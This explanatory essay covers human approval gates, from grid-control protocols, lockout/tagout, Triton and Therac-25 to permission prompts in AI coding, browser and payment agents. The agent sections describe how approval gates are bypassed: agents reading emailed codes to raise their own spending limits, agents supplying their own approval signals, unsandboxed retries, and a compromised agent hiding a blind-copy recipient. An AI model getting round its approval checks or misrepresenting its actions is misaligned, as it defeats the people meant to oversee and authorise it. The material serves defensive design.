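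Select-before-operate does not identify the operator. The basic DNP3 exchange does not prove who started it. IEC 61850 commands have fields for their origin, but the sending client fills them in. A device may also publish a flag showing that it has been selected, but according to the WinCC OA documentation, the flag does not show which client selected it. Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security* specifies that only the selecting client can proceed, but this does not identify the person using that client. Software that controls the client can send both the select and operate messages correctly and in time.

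Like the strong links in nuclear weapons, select-before-operate makes an accident unlikely to be mistaken for a command, but it offers little protection against someone who wants to send one. The IEC 61850 term "control with enhanced security" makes this limit easy to miss. NettedAutomation's *What is “Control with Enhanced Security”?* (2015) warns that the term has nothing to do with cybersecurity. It means that the device monitors the result of each command and finishes with a message reporting the outcome.

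The two-step procedure of selecting an output and then operating it protects against accidents, but it is optional. DNP3 has a "direct operate" function that selects and operates in one message, and Schneider Electric's *Control Models* lists direct control among the five models in IEC 61850. If a breaker accepts direct commands, a sender can skip the two-step procedure. Utilities can prevent this by configuring dangerous outputs to refuse direct commands. To tie a command to a particular sender's key, a utility has to add cryptographic authentication, which the companion standard IEC 62351 covers.

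### Emergency stops and padlocks

Physical gates avoid some of these difficulties because no message can operate them. The simplest is the hardwired emergency stop, a button with contacts in the circuit that powers the machine. Pressing it breaks the circuit whatever the controller's software is doing. If the button only sends a signal to the controller, stopping the machine depends on that software.

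An emergency stop is a veto, like the one held by the supervisor of an autonomous weapon. After the machine stops, it also serves as an approval gate only if the machine stays still until a person resets the button and gives a separate start command.

An emergency stop is also a poor safeguard for anyone reaching into the machine, since a colleague can reset the button. It generally interrupts a circuit but does not isolate the energy, according to J. J. Keller (2025), a publisher of compliance advice. To isolate the energy, US workplaces use *lockout/tagout*, under standard 1910.147 of OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. The standard covers maintenance during normal production only if a worker has to remove or bypass a guard or put part of the body into a danger area (OSHA, 2019).

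Lockout starts with an energy isolating device, such as a manual disconnect switch or a pipe valve, which physically prevents energy from reaching the machine. Push buttons and selector switches don't count as energy isolating devices. The worker puts a lock on the device in its safe position. eCFR's *29 CFR 1910.147* defines lockout as placing this lock so that the equipment cannot operate until someone removes it.

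When several people work on a machine, each adds a lock. A written procedure from Keene State College gives every lock a unique key and uses a hasp with room for several locks. If four electricians are inside a machine, power can return only after all four have removed their locks, so a missing approval counts as a refusal, as a fail-safe default requires. Under the same procedure, workers test for voltage at the machine itself instead of relying on a screen that software controls. They try the tester on a known live source before and after checking the machine, in case it breaks in between.

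The locks also show who is withholding consent, which select-before-operate does not. According to the trade magazine ISHN, each device must identify its user, and only the employee who applied it may remove it. As an exception, the employer may remove a lock left behind by someone who has gone home, but must first verify that the employee is not on site, make reasonable efforts to reach them, and make sure they know about the removal before they resume work. Without that last step, the employee could rely on a lock that is no longer there.

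An employer asked OSHA whether it could protect workers during minor servicing with a programmable logic controller (PLC) system that cut power to every point they might touch. OSHA said no, in a reply that its *Letters of Interpretation* appears to list under January 2008. It said that a PLC is a control circuit, not an energy isolating device, and presumed the protection ineffective because of hazards such as component failure, program errors, magnetic interference and electrical surges. These faults can occur without an attacker, and they were reason enough for OSHA not to accept software as a worker's only protection from a moving machine.

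Tags are weaker than locks because they carry a warning but don't hold anything in place. Like any rule, a tag works only as long as people follow it. The U.S. Department of Labor notes that tags are easier to remove than locks and protect employees less.

### The key left in the program position

Lockout suits a machine that should be off, but a controller that has to keep running needs a different safeguard. Many controllers have a keyswitch on the front that blocks changes to the program in the "run" position and allows them in the "program" position. Turning the key to "program" is an approval to make changes, and someone has to be at the cabinet to do it.

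However, the approval isn't tied to one change or one engineer, and it lasts until someone turns the key back. This mattered in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, where intruders installed malware called Triton on the controllers of the safety instrumented system. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the operation to a research institute controlled by the Russian government.

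The safety system was not isolated, so the intruders could reach it through the plant's other networks. The controllers' key was also in the program position while the plant was running. If the key had been at "run", the intruders could not have made arbitrary changes to the controllers' logic, and the intrusion would have been much less likely to succeed.

The plant survived partly by luck. Bugs in the malicious software caused an anomaly that several safety controllers detected, and the plant shut down into a safe state. Investigators examining the shutdown then found the intrusion. The fail-safe default worked, but a more careful intruder might not have triggered it.

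The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, fixed the vulnerability in a 2018 release, but older versions were still in use when the FBI wrote its advice. For safety systems from any manufacturer, the FBI recommends always isolating the system's network and never connecting the workstations that program the system to another network. If other software needs data from the safety system, the data should leave through a one-way gateway. The FBI also recommends a formal procedure for changing the position of the key switch, regular audits of the physical keys, and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the switch is set to "program".

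The alarm may be the most useful of these. An engineer can still leave the key in the wrong position, presumably to avoid walking to the cabinet next time, but the alarm alerts other people that it is there.

### Switching off a safety function on purpose

Plant staff sometimes have to disable a safeguard for good reasons. A technician testing a pressure sensor, for example, may have to feed it a false high reading, which would make the safety system shut down the plant. The technician therefore bypasses that one function during the test, which leaves the plant without its protection, just as if an intruder had removed it.

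IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, allows a plant to bypass a safety function under certain conditions. Somebody must authorize the bypass, and the plant must log it and limit its duration. Operators must get an indication, normally an alarm, that the function is out of service. The plant may keep running only if other measures cover the risk in the meantime, such as an operator watching a second pressure gauge, ready to press the shutdown button.

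A bypass needs a time limit because even a few hours count against the safety function's failure allowance. Suppose the function may fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. A year has 8,760 hours, so bypassing it for about nine hours a year disables it for a thousandth of the time. If dangerous pressure is equally likely at any hour and nothing else covers the gap, those nine hours use up the entire allowance, leaving none for equipment failures. A bypass forgotten for a month uses about eighty times the allowance.

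A bypass should not always end automatically when its time limit expires. If the sensor is still on the workbench, restoring the function could shut down the plant unnecessarily. Sounding an alarm at that point and requiring a new authorization to continue provides most of the same protection. The FBI's advice on the program key similarly combines permission, alarm and audit, but it doesn't include a time limit, and adding one would be sensible.

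The bypass log has to be out of reach of the people who request bypasses, and a second person's authorization helps only if that person would sometimes refuse. (Two-person control has weaknesses of its own, which belong with the problem of insiders.)

### The Therac-25

In a controlled bypass, people know that a safeguard is missing, but nobody at the hospitals that bought the Therac-25 knew that it lacked one. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government files.

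The machine treated shallow tissue with a beam of electrons. For deeper tissue, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. The machine was dangerous if it fired the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe operation. It kept the hardware protection of its predecessor, which had worked without a computer. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer from the outset and decided not to duplicate all of the hardware interlocks. A 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, but it did not justify the figure or consider software errors.

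One of the two accidents in Yakima, Washington, shows how software can skip a check without anyone intending it. A routine checked the turntable's position only if a variable was not zero. During set-up, another routine added one to this variable on every pass, several hundred times in a row. The variable occupied one byte, which can hold the values 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the position check did not run. In January 1987 an operator pressed the "set" button on one of those passes, while the turntable was still positioned for the light used to line up the patient. The machine fired at full energy with no target in place.

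AECL fixed this bug by setting the variable to a fixed number other than zero. But in February 1987 the responsible director at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote that he was not convinced there were no other errors that could cause serious injury. His doubt was reasonable, because more overdoses had followed AECL's earlier changes to the machine. AECL made those changes after an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, which it blamed on a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It claimed that the changes made the machine safer by five orders of magnitude.

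The operator approved one treatment and the machine delivered another. The screen did not reveal the mismatch, because the sensors that measured the dose could not handle so intense a beam and indicated a low dose. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the same paper, adds that after many types of malfunction an operator could resume treatment by pressing the "P" key, up to five times before the machine required a full reset. One clinic had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in an overdose testified that she had stopped reacting to malfunction messages, and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

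The FDA concluded that software alone could not assure the machine's safety. The final repair plan of July 1987 therefore added an independent circuit to cut the beam after a single excessive pulse, and it prevented the beam from starting with the turntable in the wrong position. It also required the operator to re-enter all the treatment values before restarting after a dose-related interruption. A new foot switch allowed certain parts to move only while the operator held it down.

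Huff (2003) reports in *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* that the refitted machines stayed in service with no further reported accidents. This is encouraging but doesn't isolate the cause, since there were only eleven machines and AECL changed much of the hardware and software at once. The Therac-20 offers a better comparison. Leveson and Turner found that it contained the same software error that caused the deaths in Tyler, Texas, but that its hardware interlocks limited the consequences.

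Because the Therac-20's interlocks prevented injuries, nobody recognized the error in its software until after the Therac-25 accidents. Software can look reliable for years while the hardware around it is preventing its mistakes from causing harm. An engineer who removes an interlock because it never seems to be needed may be relying on this kind of record. A log of every time the interlock intervenes would show more accurately how often it is needed. The Therac-25's users asked AECL for a printed audit trail, but AECL replied that the computer didn't have enough memory.

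Leveson and Turner advised engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Such a backup may fail from the same cause as the system it is supposed to check.

### What the guidance on AI asks for

AI software might now also take over work from interlocks and operators. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners covers AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical processes. It places most predictive models at levels 0 to 3 of the plant and most language models on the business networks, where they work on exported data. It states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can fabricate plausible but false answers.

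The guidance separates AI systems that make recommendations from those that directly influence control. A recommendation, such as replacing a bearing next week, can go through the plant's existing process for approving changes. Systems that directly influence control call for more caution because a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. For these systems, the agencies advise plant owners to limit what AI may do without a human in the loop. They suggest adding points where a person must step in, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the machine's state.

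The guidance says "limit", which is weaker than "forbid", and does not specify which component should hold back the action while the person decides. If the AI system determines whether a threshold has been crossed, it can fail to request approval. To enforce the approval step, a designer should put the threshold in a controller that the AI system cannot reprogram and connect that controller to a sensor that the AI system cannot adjust. The guidance partly addresses this problem by suggesting that staff learn to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

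The guidance's advice on networks is stronger because it doesn't rely on anyone paying attention. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system standing access into it. An AI system with no path into the network cannot send commands, so its recommendations take effect only if a person acts on them through the normal controls. This separation becomes harder to maintain as manufacturers build AI into the devices themselves, some of which may need an internet connection to work. The agencies tell owners to demand details of these AI features from vendors and to secure the ability to turn them off.

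Another recommendation is that logs record an AI system under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. An investigator could then see whether a person or a model issued a command. The origin fields in the IEC 61850 grid protocol cannot establish this if the sender fills them in.

In their voluntary 2025 guidance, the agencies list bypasses of safety processes among the risks of AI, and they want every AI-enabled process to have a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. They also state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. But they do not tell owners to keep AI away from the safety instrumented system, or to keep that system on its own network. The FBI's 2022 advice on isolation is plainer, and an owner who adds AI to a plant should apply it along with the 2025 guidance.

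Newer publications add urgency more than detail. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published in October 2026, covering preparation through recovery and reporting. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026), from the same month, describes a laboratory test in which AI agents moved industrial equipment within minutes. At that speed, an operator who can only object afterwards has little time to act.

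The fallback to manual control may be the weakest part of these plans. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails, and those skills may already be scarce. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, in which only 15% of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. A refinery can shut down safely and wait, though it loses money, but a water utility has to keep supplying its customers. A water plant operator who cannot run the plant by hand is therefore poorly placed to reject the automation's proposals.

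## Approval in AI agents: where the permission prompt runs

An AI agent's approval gate is usually a program, unlike a worker's padlock, which hangs on a switch that no software can operate. The gate often runs on the same computer as the agent's tools, under the same user account.

An AI model can't open a file or send an email by itself. It produces text, and some of that text is a *tool call*, a request to run a named tool with particular inputs. The *harness*, the program around the model, reads the tool call and runs the tool. This makes the harness a natural place for a gate, because it can hold the call back, show the user a permission prompt and run the tool only after a yes. Other products put the question or the enforcement elsewhere:

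| Product | What asks | What enforces | What the agent shares with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent on the user's computer | The harness | The harness, sometimes with the operating system | The computer, and usually the user's account on it |
| Developer framework | An application the developer writes | The framework's code, when it resumes the run | Often the same running program |
| Browser agent | The browser or an extension, and sometimes the website | The same component that asks | The browser, including the sites where the user is logged in |
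| Remote service, such as a wallet | The service, for example by email | The service, on its own servers | Possibly the mailbox that receives the question |

### Coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. When the model wants to run a project's tests, the permission prompt shows a short description, the exact command and several possible answers. Anthropic's documentation states that the harness, the software that runs the model, enforces the permission rules, not the model itself. Written instructions affect what the model tries to do, but not what the harness allows.

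The harness checks three kinds of rules in order: deny rules block a call, ask rules bring up a prompt, and allow rules let the call run without one. A broad deny rule therefore overrides a narrow allow rule. In Manual mode, where the user answers the prompts, most commands that only read files run without one. As a fail-safe default, the harness brings up a prompt for any command it can't fully parse and any command longer than 10,000 characters.

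Rules for shell commands check only the text of the command, so they can miss a program that is started in a different way. Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule isn't a security boundary around the program. File rules cover the harness's own file tools and the file commands it recognizes, but not a script that opens files itself. Neither kind of rule provides complete mediation, in which every access is checked, so the fix has to come from a mechanism below the harness that covers every file access.

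Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies on such a lower layer from the start. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox, which limits what commands can do, and an approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask for approval. By default on a user's computer, Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. A stricter policy, "untrusted", makes Codex ask before running any command outside a trusted set.

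Codex also has a cloud version that runs in containers (isolated environments) on machines OpenAI manages, with no access to the user's computer. The agent works offline by default, and the system removes any configured passwords and keys before the agent starts. Stripe's Link similarly keeps the owner's real card number from the agent.

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) observes that when an agent's harness runs on the user's own computer, an approval is only a signal from code on the same machine as the agent. An agent with broad enough access could supply that signal itself or change the files that configure the gate. Permissions and sandboxes often prevent this, but the researchers consider them a relatively weak foundation.

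The problem grows with the agent's access. OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, runs in the background with system-level access to its owner's machine and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) sorts OpenClaw's known vulnerabilities into six categories, one of which is bypass of the approval system.

### How a sandbox supports the gate

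The sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around a running program. If an agent's command tries to save a file outside the project folder, the operating system blocks it, however the command is written. The agent must then ask the harness to run the command with more access. The harness runs outside the sandbox and can ask the user to approve the request. The sandbox therefore makes the gate the only route to the action, which was the first of the five requirements. Without the sandbox, the prompt covers only the actions the harness recognizes.

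The sandbox boundary has to cover both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with open network access could send out private files, while an agent with open file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access. Network traffic from Claude Code's sandbox goes through a relay program outside the sandbox. A request for a new domain brings up a prompt, according to Anthropic's May 2026 guide *Sandboxing*.

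A sandbox can also protect the gate's settings. Codex makes the folder with its own project settings read-only but lets the agent write to the rest of the project. Claude Code also has protected paths, and Anthropic says Claude Code never automatically approves writes to them, except in modes that skip all approvals.

Codex's sandbox is on by default. Claude Code's is off by default, according to Anthropic, and when on, covers only shell commands. The file tools run outside it under the permission rules, and so do local tool servers and the user's own helper scripts. On native Windows, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox.

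By default, Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox if the sandbox can't start, for example because a software package is missing. A company that relies on the sandbox should turn on the setting that makes Claude Code exit instead.

Another gap appears when a command fails inside the sandbox and the agent retries it outside. In Manual mode, the user normally sees a prompt labelled "unsandboxed", but an allow rule for that command also approves the retry, so no prompt appears. A user who wrote the rule with the sandbox in mind has probably approved more than they meant to. The approval lacks binding because it doesn't distinguish a sandboxed command from an unsandboxed one. Users can fix this by adding a rule that always triggers a prompt for retries on the command line, or by turning retries off.

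Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code inside a container or similar boundary to cover the parts that the command sandbox leaves out. This protects the rest of the computer but doesn't separate the permission prompt from the agent, because both are inside the boundary. Running the commands in a second sandbox inside the container would restore the separation. OpenAI's example container for Codex supports this arrangement.

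A sandbox cannot protect an account that the agent is supposed to use. If the owner has connected a mailbox, the agent can read and send mail through a permitted route, and only a gate on the mail tool will stop a particular message.

### The Model Context Protocol's text on consent

Agents reach many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The application is called the host, and servers provide the tools. An approval step that every MCP server could rely on would be valuable, because one server may receive calls from many hosts.

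The general text of the Model Context Protocol standard states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but also that the protocol itself can't enforce this. An ordinary tool call includes the tool's name and inputs but no proof that a person approved it, so the server has to trust the host.

Even as a rule for hosts, the sentence is not formally binding, because this standard gives words such as "must" their binding meaning only in capital letters, and here the word is in lower case. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses capitals, but with the weaker word "SHOULD". Under that version, a human should always be able to deny a tool call, and the host's software should ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user the tool's inputs first. Developers can choose the form of interaction. A host that never asks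 anyone can therefore still formally conform to the standard, though it ignores a strong recommendation.

Tools can also come with labels, called annotations, that describe their behavior. The standard requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Codex always asks for approval when a tool's annotations mark it as destructive, but this rule works only if the annotations are accurate. A destructive tool that leaves the label off needs another rule, such as an approval setting that the user chooses for it.

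A server sometimes needs input from the user in the middle of a call. It can have the host show a form, or it can send the user to a separate web page. Model Context Protocol (2025), the November version of the standard, requires the web page for passwords and for credentials that authorize transactions, which keeps them out of the host, where the agent might reach them. It also requires the host to display the page's domain and get consent before opening it. Model Context Protocol (2026) keeps both methods but lets a host support only one, and it forbids servers from using a method the host lacks. If the host supports only forms, a careful server should refuse an action that needs a payment credential.

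### Frameworks that pause a run

Many companies build their own agents from a framework, a library of ready-made code. Two of the best known, LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, have a built-in way to wait for a human. When the agent reaches a tool call that needs approval, the framework stops the run and saves its state, including the pending call. The developer's application then shows the request to the person, perhaps on a web page or in a work chat. If the person approves, the application resumes the run and the framework executes the call.

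The framework enforces the pause, but the developer's application controls what the person sees and whose answer counts. During the pause, the pending action is stored as data. If the framework doesn't check that data when it resumes, anyone who can change the data can change which action the approval allows.

Some frameworks also let a developer attach several checks to the same call, and their order matters. In the Claude Agent SDK, a developer's script can inspect a call before the permission rules apply. Anthropic specifies that the script's approval doesn't override deny and ask rules, so a badly written script can't silently remove a check that the rules require.

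### The October 2026 audit

*Approve What, Exactly?*, by Kodathala and colleagues, includes an audit of ten agent runtimes, mostly frameworks of this kind. They wrote a test program for each runtime and ran nine of them in isolated environments, with a dummy in place of the AI model so that variation in a model's output could not affect the results. They examined the tenth, OpenClaw, only by reading its released code. CrewAI and AutoGen each have two approval mechanisms, so there are twelve rows of results.

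To test binding, Kodathala and colleagues checked who could change an action after someone had approved it. (An approver who edits the action is using the gate properly, so that didn't count.) A runtime passed if neither a caller of its resume function nor someone with write access to its stored data could change what ran. It got a partial mark if it withstood only the caller. These are the measured results:

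| Runtime | Binding | Single use | Limit on floods of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | Partial | None |
| LangGraph | Fail | Partial | None |
| Google ADK | Partial | Partial | None |
| Agno | Fail | Partial | None |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | Partial | None |
| CrewAI, check before each tool call | Fail (low severity) | Pass | Not tested |
| AutoGen, approval of code | Pass | Pass | Not tested |
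| AutoGen, general user input | Not applicable | Not applicable | None |
| MCP Python SDK | Pass | Not applicable | None |

Of the eight rows where binding could be measured, three pass, one is partial and four fail. The repair can be seen in the OpenAI Agents SDK, which ties each call's identifier to one fixed set of inputs and rejects a resumed run in which they differ. The four that fail make no equivalent comparison between the approved action and the one about to run. Updating doesn't always help. The newest release of Agno in the audit had fixed one fault in the reuse of approvals but still failed on binding.

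Single use was harder to judge. In five rows, an approval works only once while the run moves forward, but works again if someone restores the run to an earlier saved point, because the approval carries no random number or expiry time. An engineer could presumably cause this by accident when restoring a run after a crash. The passing CrewAI and AutoGen gates prompt for approval again on every call.

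None of the seven rows tested for floods had a limit on the number of requests. In the five runtimes with a built-in pause, one model turn could send a person 20 approval requests at once.

The researchers also concluded that no runtime produces an approval record that an outsider could verify, because approvals are stored as unsigned flags. Unlike the other findings, this one comes from reading source code and documentation, as do all the marks for how a runtime displays a request. The counts above exclude the audit's 32 judgments of this kind. Because the researchers assumed a fully hostile agent, they counted the approval gate as reachable wherever the approval code runs in the agent's own process, without measuring whether the agent could reach it.

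The results also provide little evidence about finished products, because Kodathala and colleagues wrote manual test procedures for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor but did not run them. They acknowledge that a careful team can close several of the gaps by displaying the inputs properly, storing each approval with a one-time number and resuming runs only from a trusted service. That seems fair, since a framework is a set of parts. But the developer has to know that those parts are missing, and can't tell this from a demonstration in which the pause appears to work.

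### Browser agents

A browser agent clicks and types on websites for its user. It may be an extension, such as Claude in Chrome, or part of the browser, as in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. The browser software usually shows the permission prompt and enforces the user's answer. Codex can also use a browser, and OpenAI lists access to a new website among the actions that need approval. This kind of approval controls which sites the agent visits more than what it does there. For example, a user who approves a shop's website so that the agent can compare prices also gives it access to a site where purchases are made.

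A website can add its own approval step, as when a bank sends the user a code before a transfer. The bank enforces the approval on its own servers, which the agent doesn't control. But browsers keep people logged in, so if the bank emails the code, the agent may be able to read it in the user's webmail in the same browser, and the second requirement fails. Running the agent in a browser profile that isn't logged in to the user's email would prevent this, as long as the agent can't reach the email some other way.

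The website also has trouble telling whether the user handed approvals over to the agent or the agent took them. According to Breckenridge and colleagues, some banks have responded by blocking agents or giving them read-only access. This solution is blunt but sound for the bank, because an agent that can't start a transfer never needs approval for one.

Some agents control the whole desktop instead of one browser. Claude Code's version runs on the user's actual desktop, without isolation, and asks for permission app by app. Permission for an app is even broader than permission for a website.

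### Wallets and other remote services

Payment services for agents run the approval check farther from the agent, on their own servers. Coinbase and Circle both offer cryptocurrency wallets that an agent can operate within limits set by the owner. The agent can spend up to the limit without asking, but a human has to approve any change to the limit. Because the check runs on the service's servers, control of the owner's computer isn't enough to skip it.

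However, an agent may only need to answer the approval request itself. To change an agent's limit, Circle emails the owner a one-time code and makes the change when someone enters it. Personal agents often manage their owner's email, so they can read the code, and in tests by Breckenridge and colleagues many agents used it to raise their own limit. This is spoofing, and preventing it requires an approval channel that the agent can't answer.

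After the researchers reported their results, Circle added a warning against this configuration to its documentation. The warning will help owners who read it, but the approval step still works the same way. A fix would send the approval request to a device or app that the agent cannot access.

### Disputes over misleading dialogs

In 2025 and 2026, security researchers disclosed that the approval dialogs of several agent products could show one action while the product carried out another. The vendors disagreed about whether this was a vulnerability.

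Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* covers the 2025 reports. Anthropic classed the reports it received that August as informational. Microsoft acknowledged a report in October and later closed it without a fix, saying the behavior did not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability.

The response was different in early 2026, when the security company Wiz reported to six vendors that an approval dialog could name one file while the change went to another. The mismatch involved links, which are files that point to other files. Amazon, Google and Cursor treated it as a vulnerability and shipped fixes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Cursor's fix came in version 3.0, with a public vulnerability number. Anthropic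 added a warning to Claude Code and attributed it to an internal review that predated Wiz's report.

Claude Code now checks both the path the agent requested and the file it leads to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. When a tool opens the approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location the check approved, which is a form of binding.

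The underlying dispute is about who should notice that a project folder is deceptive. A vendor can argue that users choose which folders to open and trust. But a user who chooses badly still depends on the dialog to show what is about to happen, and can't object to a change to a file it doesn't name. If approving a change to one file releases a change to another, that is spoofing, regardless of who is to blame for the folder, and the dialog lacks trusted rendering. Classifying the flaw as a vulnerability also helps customers, because once the vendor accepts it as one and gives it a number, they can look up which versions are safe.

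ITPro describes a more basic fault in Windsurf, another coding tool. In Wiz's tests, Windsurf's agent wrote changes to disk before the user had accepted or rejected them. The reject button can undo a change, but it can't prevent what happened between the write and the rejection. To be an approval gate, the tool would have to wait for the user's answer before writing.

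## Showing the person the action that will run

Reading an approval dialog carefully does not protect a user if the dialog describes the action falsely.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with permission prompts for agents that work in a web browser. The usual prompt describes an action using labels from the web page or text the model wrote. Someone who controls the page can influence both, because the model reads the page too. The user approves if the description fits the task, so a harmful action with a suitable description gets through. Trusted rendering uses neither the page's labels nor the model's text to describe the action.

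### An email with one recipient too many

Kodathala and colleagues give a simple example. The owner asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent, which an attacker has compromised, prepares that email and adds a blind copy to an outside address. These are the two versions of the approval request:

| | As the agent describes it | As the trusted card shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Sending report.txt to boss@example.test | SEND to boss@example.test and collector@example.test |
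| Warning | None | Two recipients, both listed |
| Details | The subject, "Weekly report" | Every field of the email, including the blind copy |
| The agent's own words | The entire message | A box at the bottom, marked as untrusted |

Everything in the agent's description is true. It leaves out the second recipient, so a check for false statements would find nothing wrong.

A gateway on a separate computer receives the email as a set of named fields and builds the card from them. After the owner's phone has signed a digest of the action, the gateway sends the email it stored. The card's heading lists every recipient. The card makes invisible characters visible and shortens long values, so that padding can't push the important part off the screen. Field names that the agent chose appear in a separate section so that they can't be mistaken for the gateway's labels.

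Different actions must also produce different cards. Kodathala and colleagues found a case where this failed when they tested the forms that servers can show users through the Model Context Protocol. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, because the server wrote the message and the software passed it on unchanged. A card built from the payment's own fields would have shown the approver the difference.

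The sample card for the payment protocol AP2 has a milder form of this problem. It shows a name that the seller chooses, but the seller's identifier determines who gets paid, so two sellers can look the same. Showing the identifier next to the name would fix that.

### What you see is what you sign

Digital signature researchers met the same problem decades ago. A smart card can keep a signing key safe from the computer it is plugged into, but it has no screen to show the owner what it is signing. *Providing authentication to messages signed with a smart card in hostile environments* (Stabell-Kulø, Arild and Myrvang, 1999) points out that the card will sign any data the computer sends it. The owner therefore has to trust the computer as much as the card, in which case the computer might as well do the signing.

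In their workaround, a server checks the signature and sends back the signed text, scrambled with a table of random numbers that only the server and the owner have. The owner repeats the arithmetic by hand, letter by letter, and releases a secret number if the results match. The signature doesn't count until the owner does this. Experienced users needed three to four seconds per character, so the sample message, a 23-character order to pay someone $500, would take over a minute. The researchers also mentioned an easier solution, a device with its own small display.

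This requirement became known as "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS), though it can't hold literally. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues point out in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that signers never see the bits they sign, only one possible representation of them. A program always has to translate the bits into that representation, and the security of the signature depends on who controls the program.

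Many systems have operated without a trustworthy display. Estonians have made hundreds of millions of electronic signatures since the country introduced its ID card, according to a University of Tartu thesis, *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture*. When they sign through a browser, they are *blind signing*, because the service provider supplies only a digest of the document and the signer can't verify what the digest represents.

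Hardware wallets for cryptocurrency come closer to the ideal. These small devices hold the owner's private keys and have their own screens. The computer proposes a transaction, the device displays it, and the owner confirms it on the device. (Android Protected Confirmation applies the same idea inside a phone.) Websites can't alter the device's screen, as Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) notes, so even a compromised computer shouldn't be able to misrepresent a payment. But the owner may not understand what the screen displays, as happened in the largest of these thefts.

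### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit was making a routine transfer of ether, the Ethereum network's currency, from one of its cold wallets, which hold reserves. Bybit (2025) reported that day that an attack had masked the signing interface and taken control of the wallet. Kitco News' *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the interface displayed the correct address while the underlying logic was different. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion.

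Bybit managed the wallet through Safe{Wallet}, a service that requires several people to approve each transaction. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the attackers compromised a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and altered the web page on which signers review transactions. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation confirmed that the machine was compromised and wrote that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's source code or contracts (the programs on Ethereum that hold the funds). In a press release six days after the theft, Bybit (2025) said that two forensic firms had found no sign of a compromise in its own systems. These statements are compatible because the published code could be sound while the signers' browsers ran an altered version of it.

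The signers used their own keys, so nobody had to forge a signature. Their signatures also matched the transaction that ran, so binding held. But the system lacked trusted rendering, and the signers approved a transaction that their interface had described incorrectly. Requiring several signers gave little extra protection against this common-cause failure, since one altered interface could mislead them all.

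The signing devices could offer a trusted path and should have provided an independent check. Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster* reports that Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, admitted that he hadn't fully verified the transaction on his Ledger hardware wallet. Trail of Bits, however, doubts that most people could have spotted the problem. The crucial differences from an ordinary transfer were the destination address and a single digit for the type of operation, in data that was close to unreadable.

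A thorough signer could have made up for this by comparing the transaction on the main computer, the device and a second computer. Trail of Bits estimates that the comparison takes several minutes per transaction and considers it unrealistic for ordinary users. It also seems unreliable at an exchange, where transfers are routine and nearly all are fine.

### Making transactions readable

The fix under way is *clear signing*, in which the wallet translates a transaction into plain language on its own screen. Ledger, the hardware wallet maker, introduced it in 2023. In *Clear Signing*, Bruikman (2026) announced an open standard for it in May 2026, with the Ethereum Foundation maintaining the registry. Bruikman also named Bybit among the losses that blind signing had contributed to.

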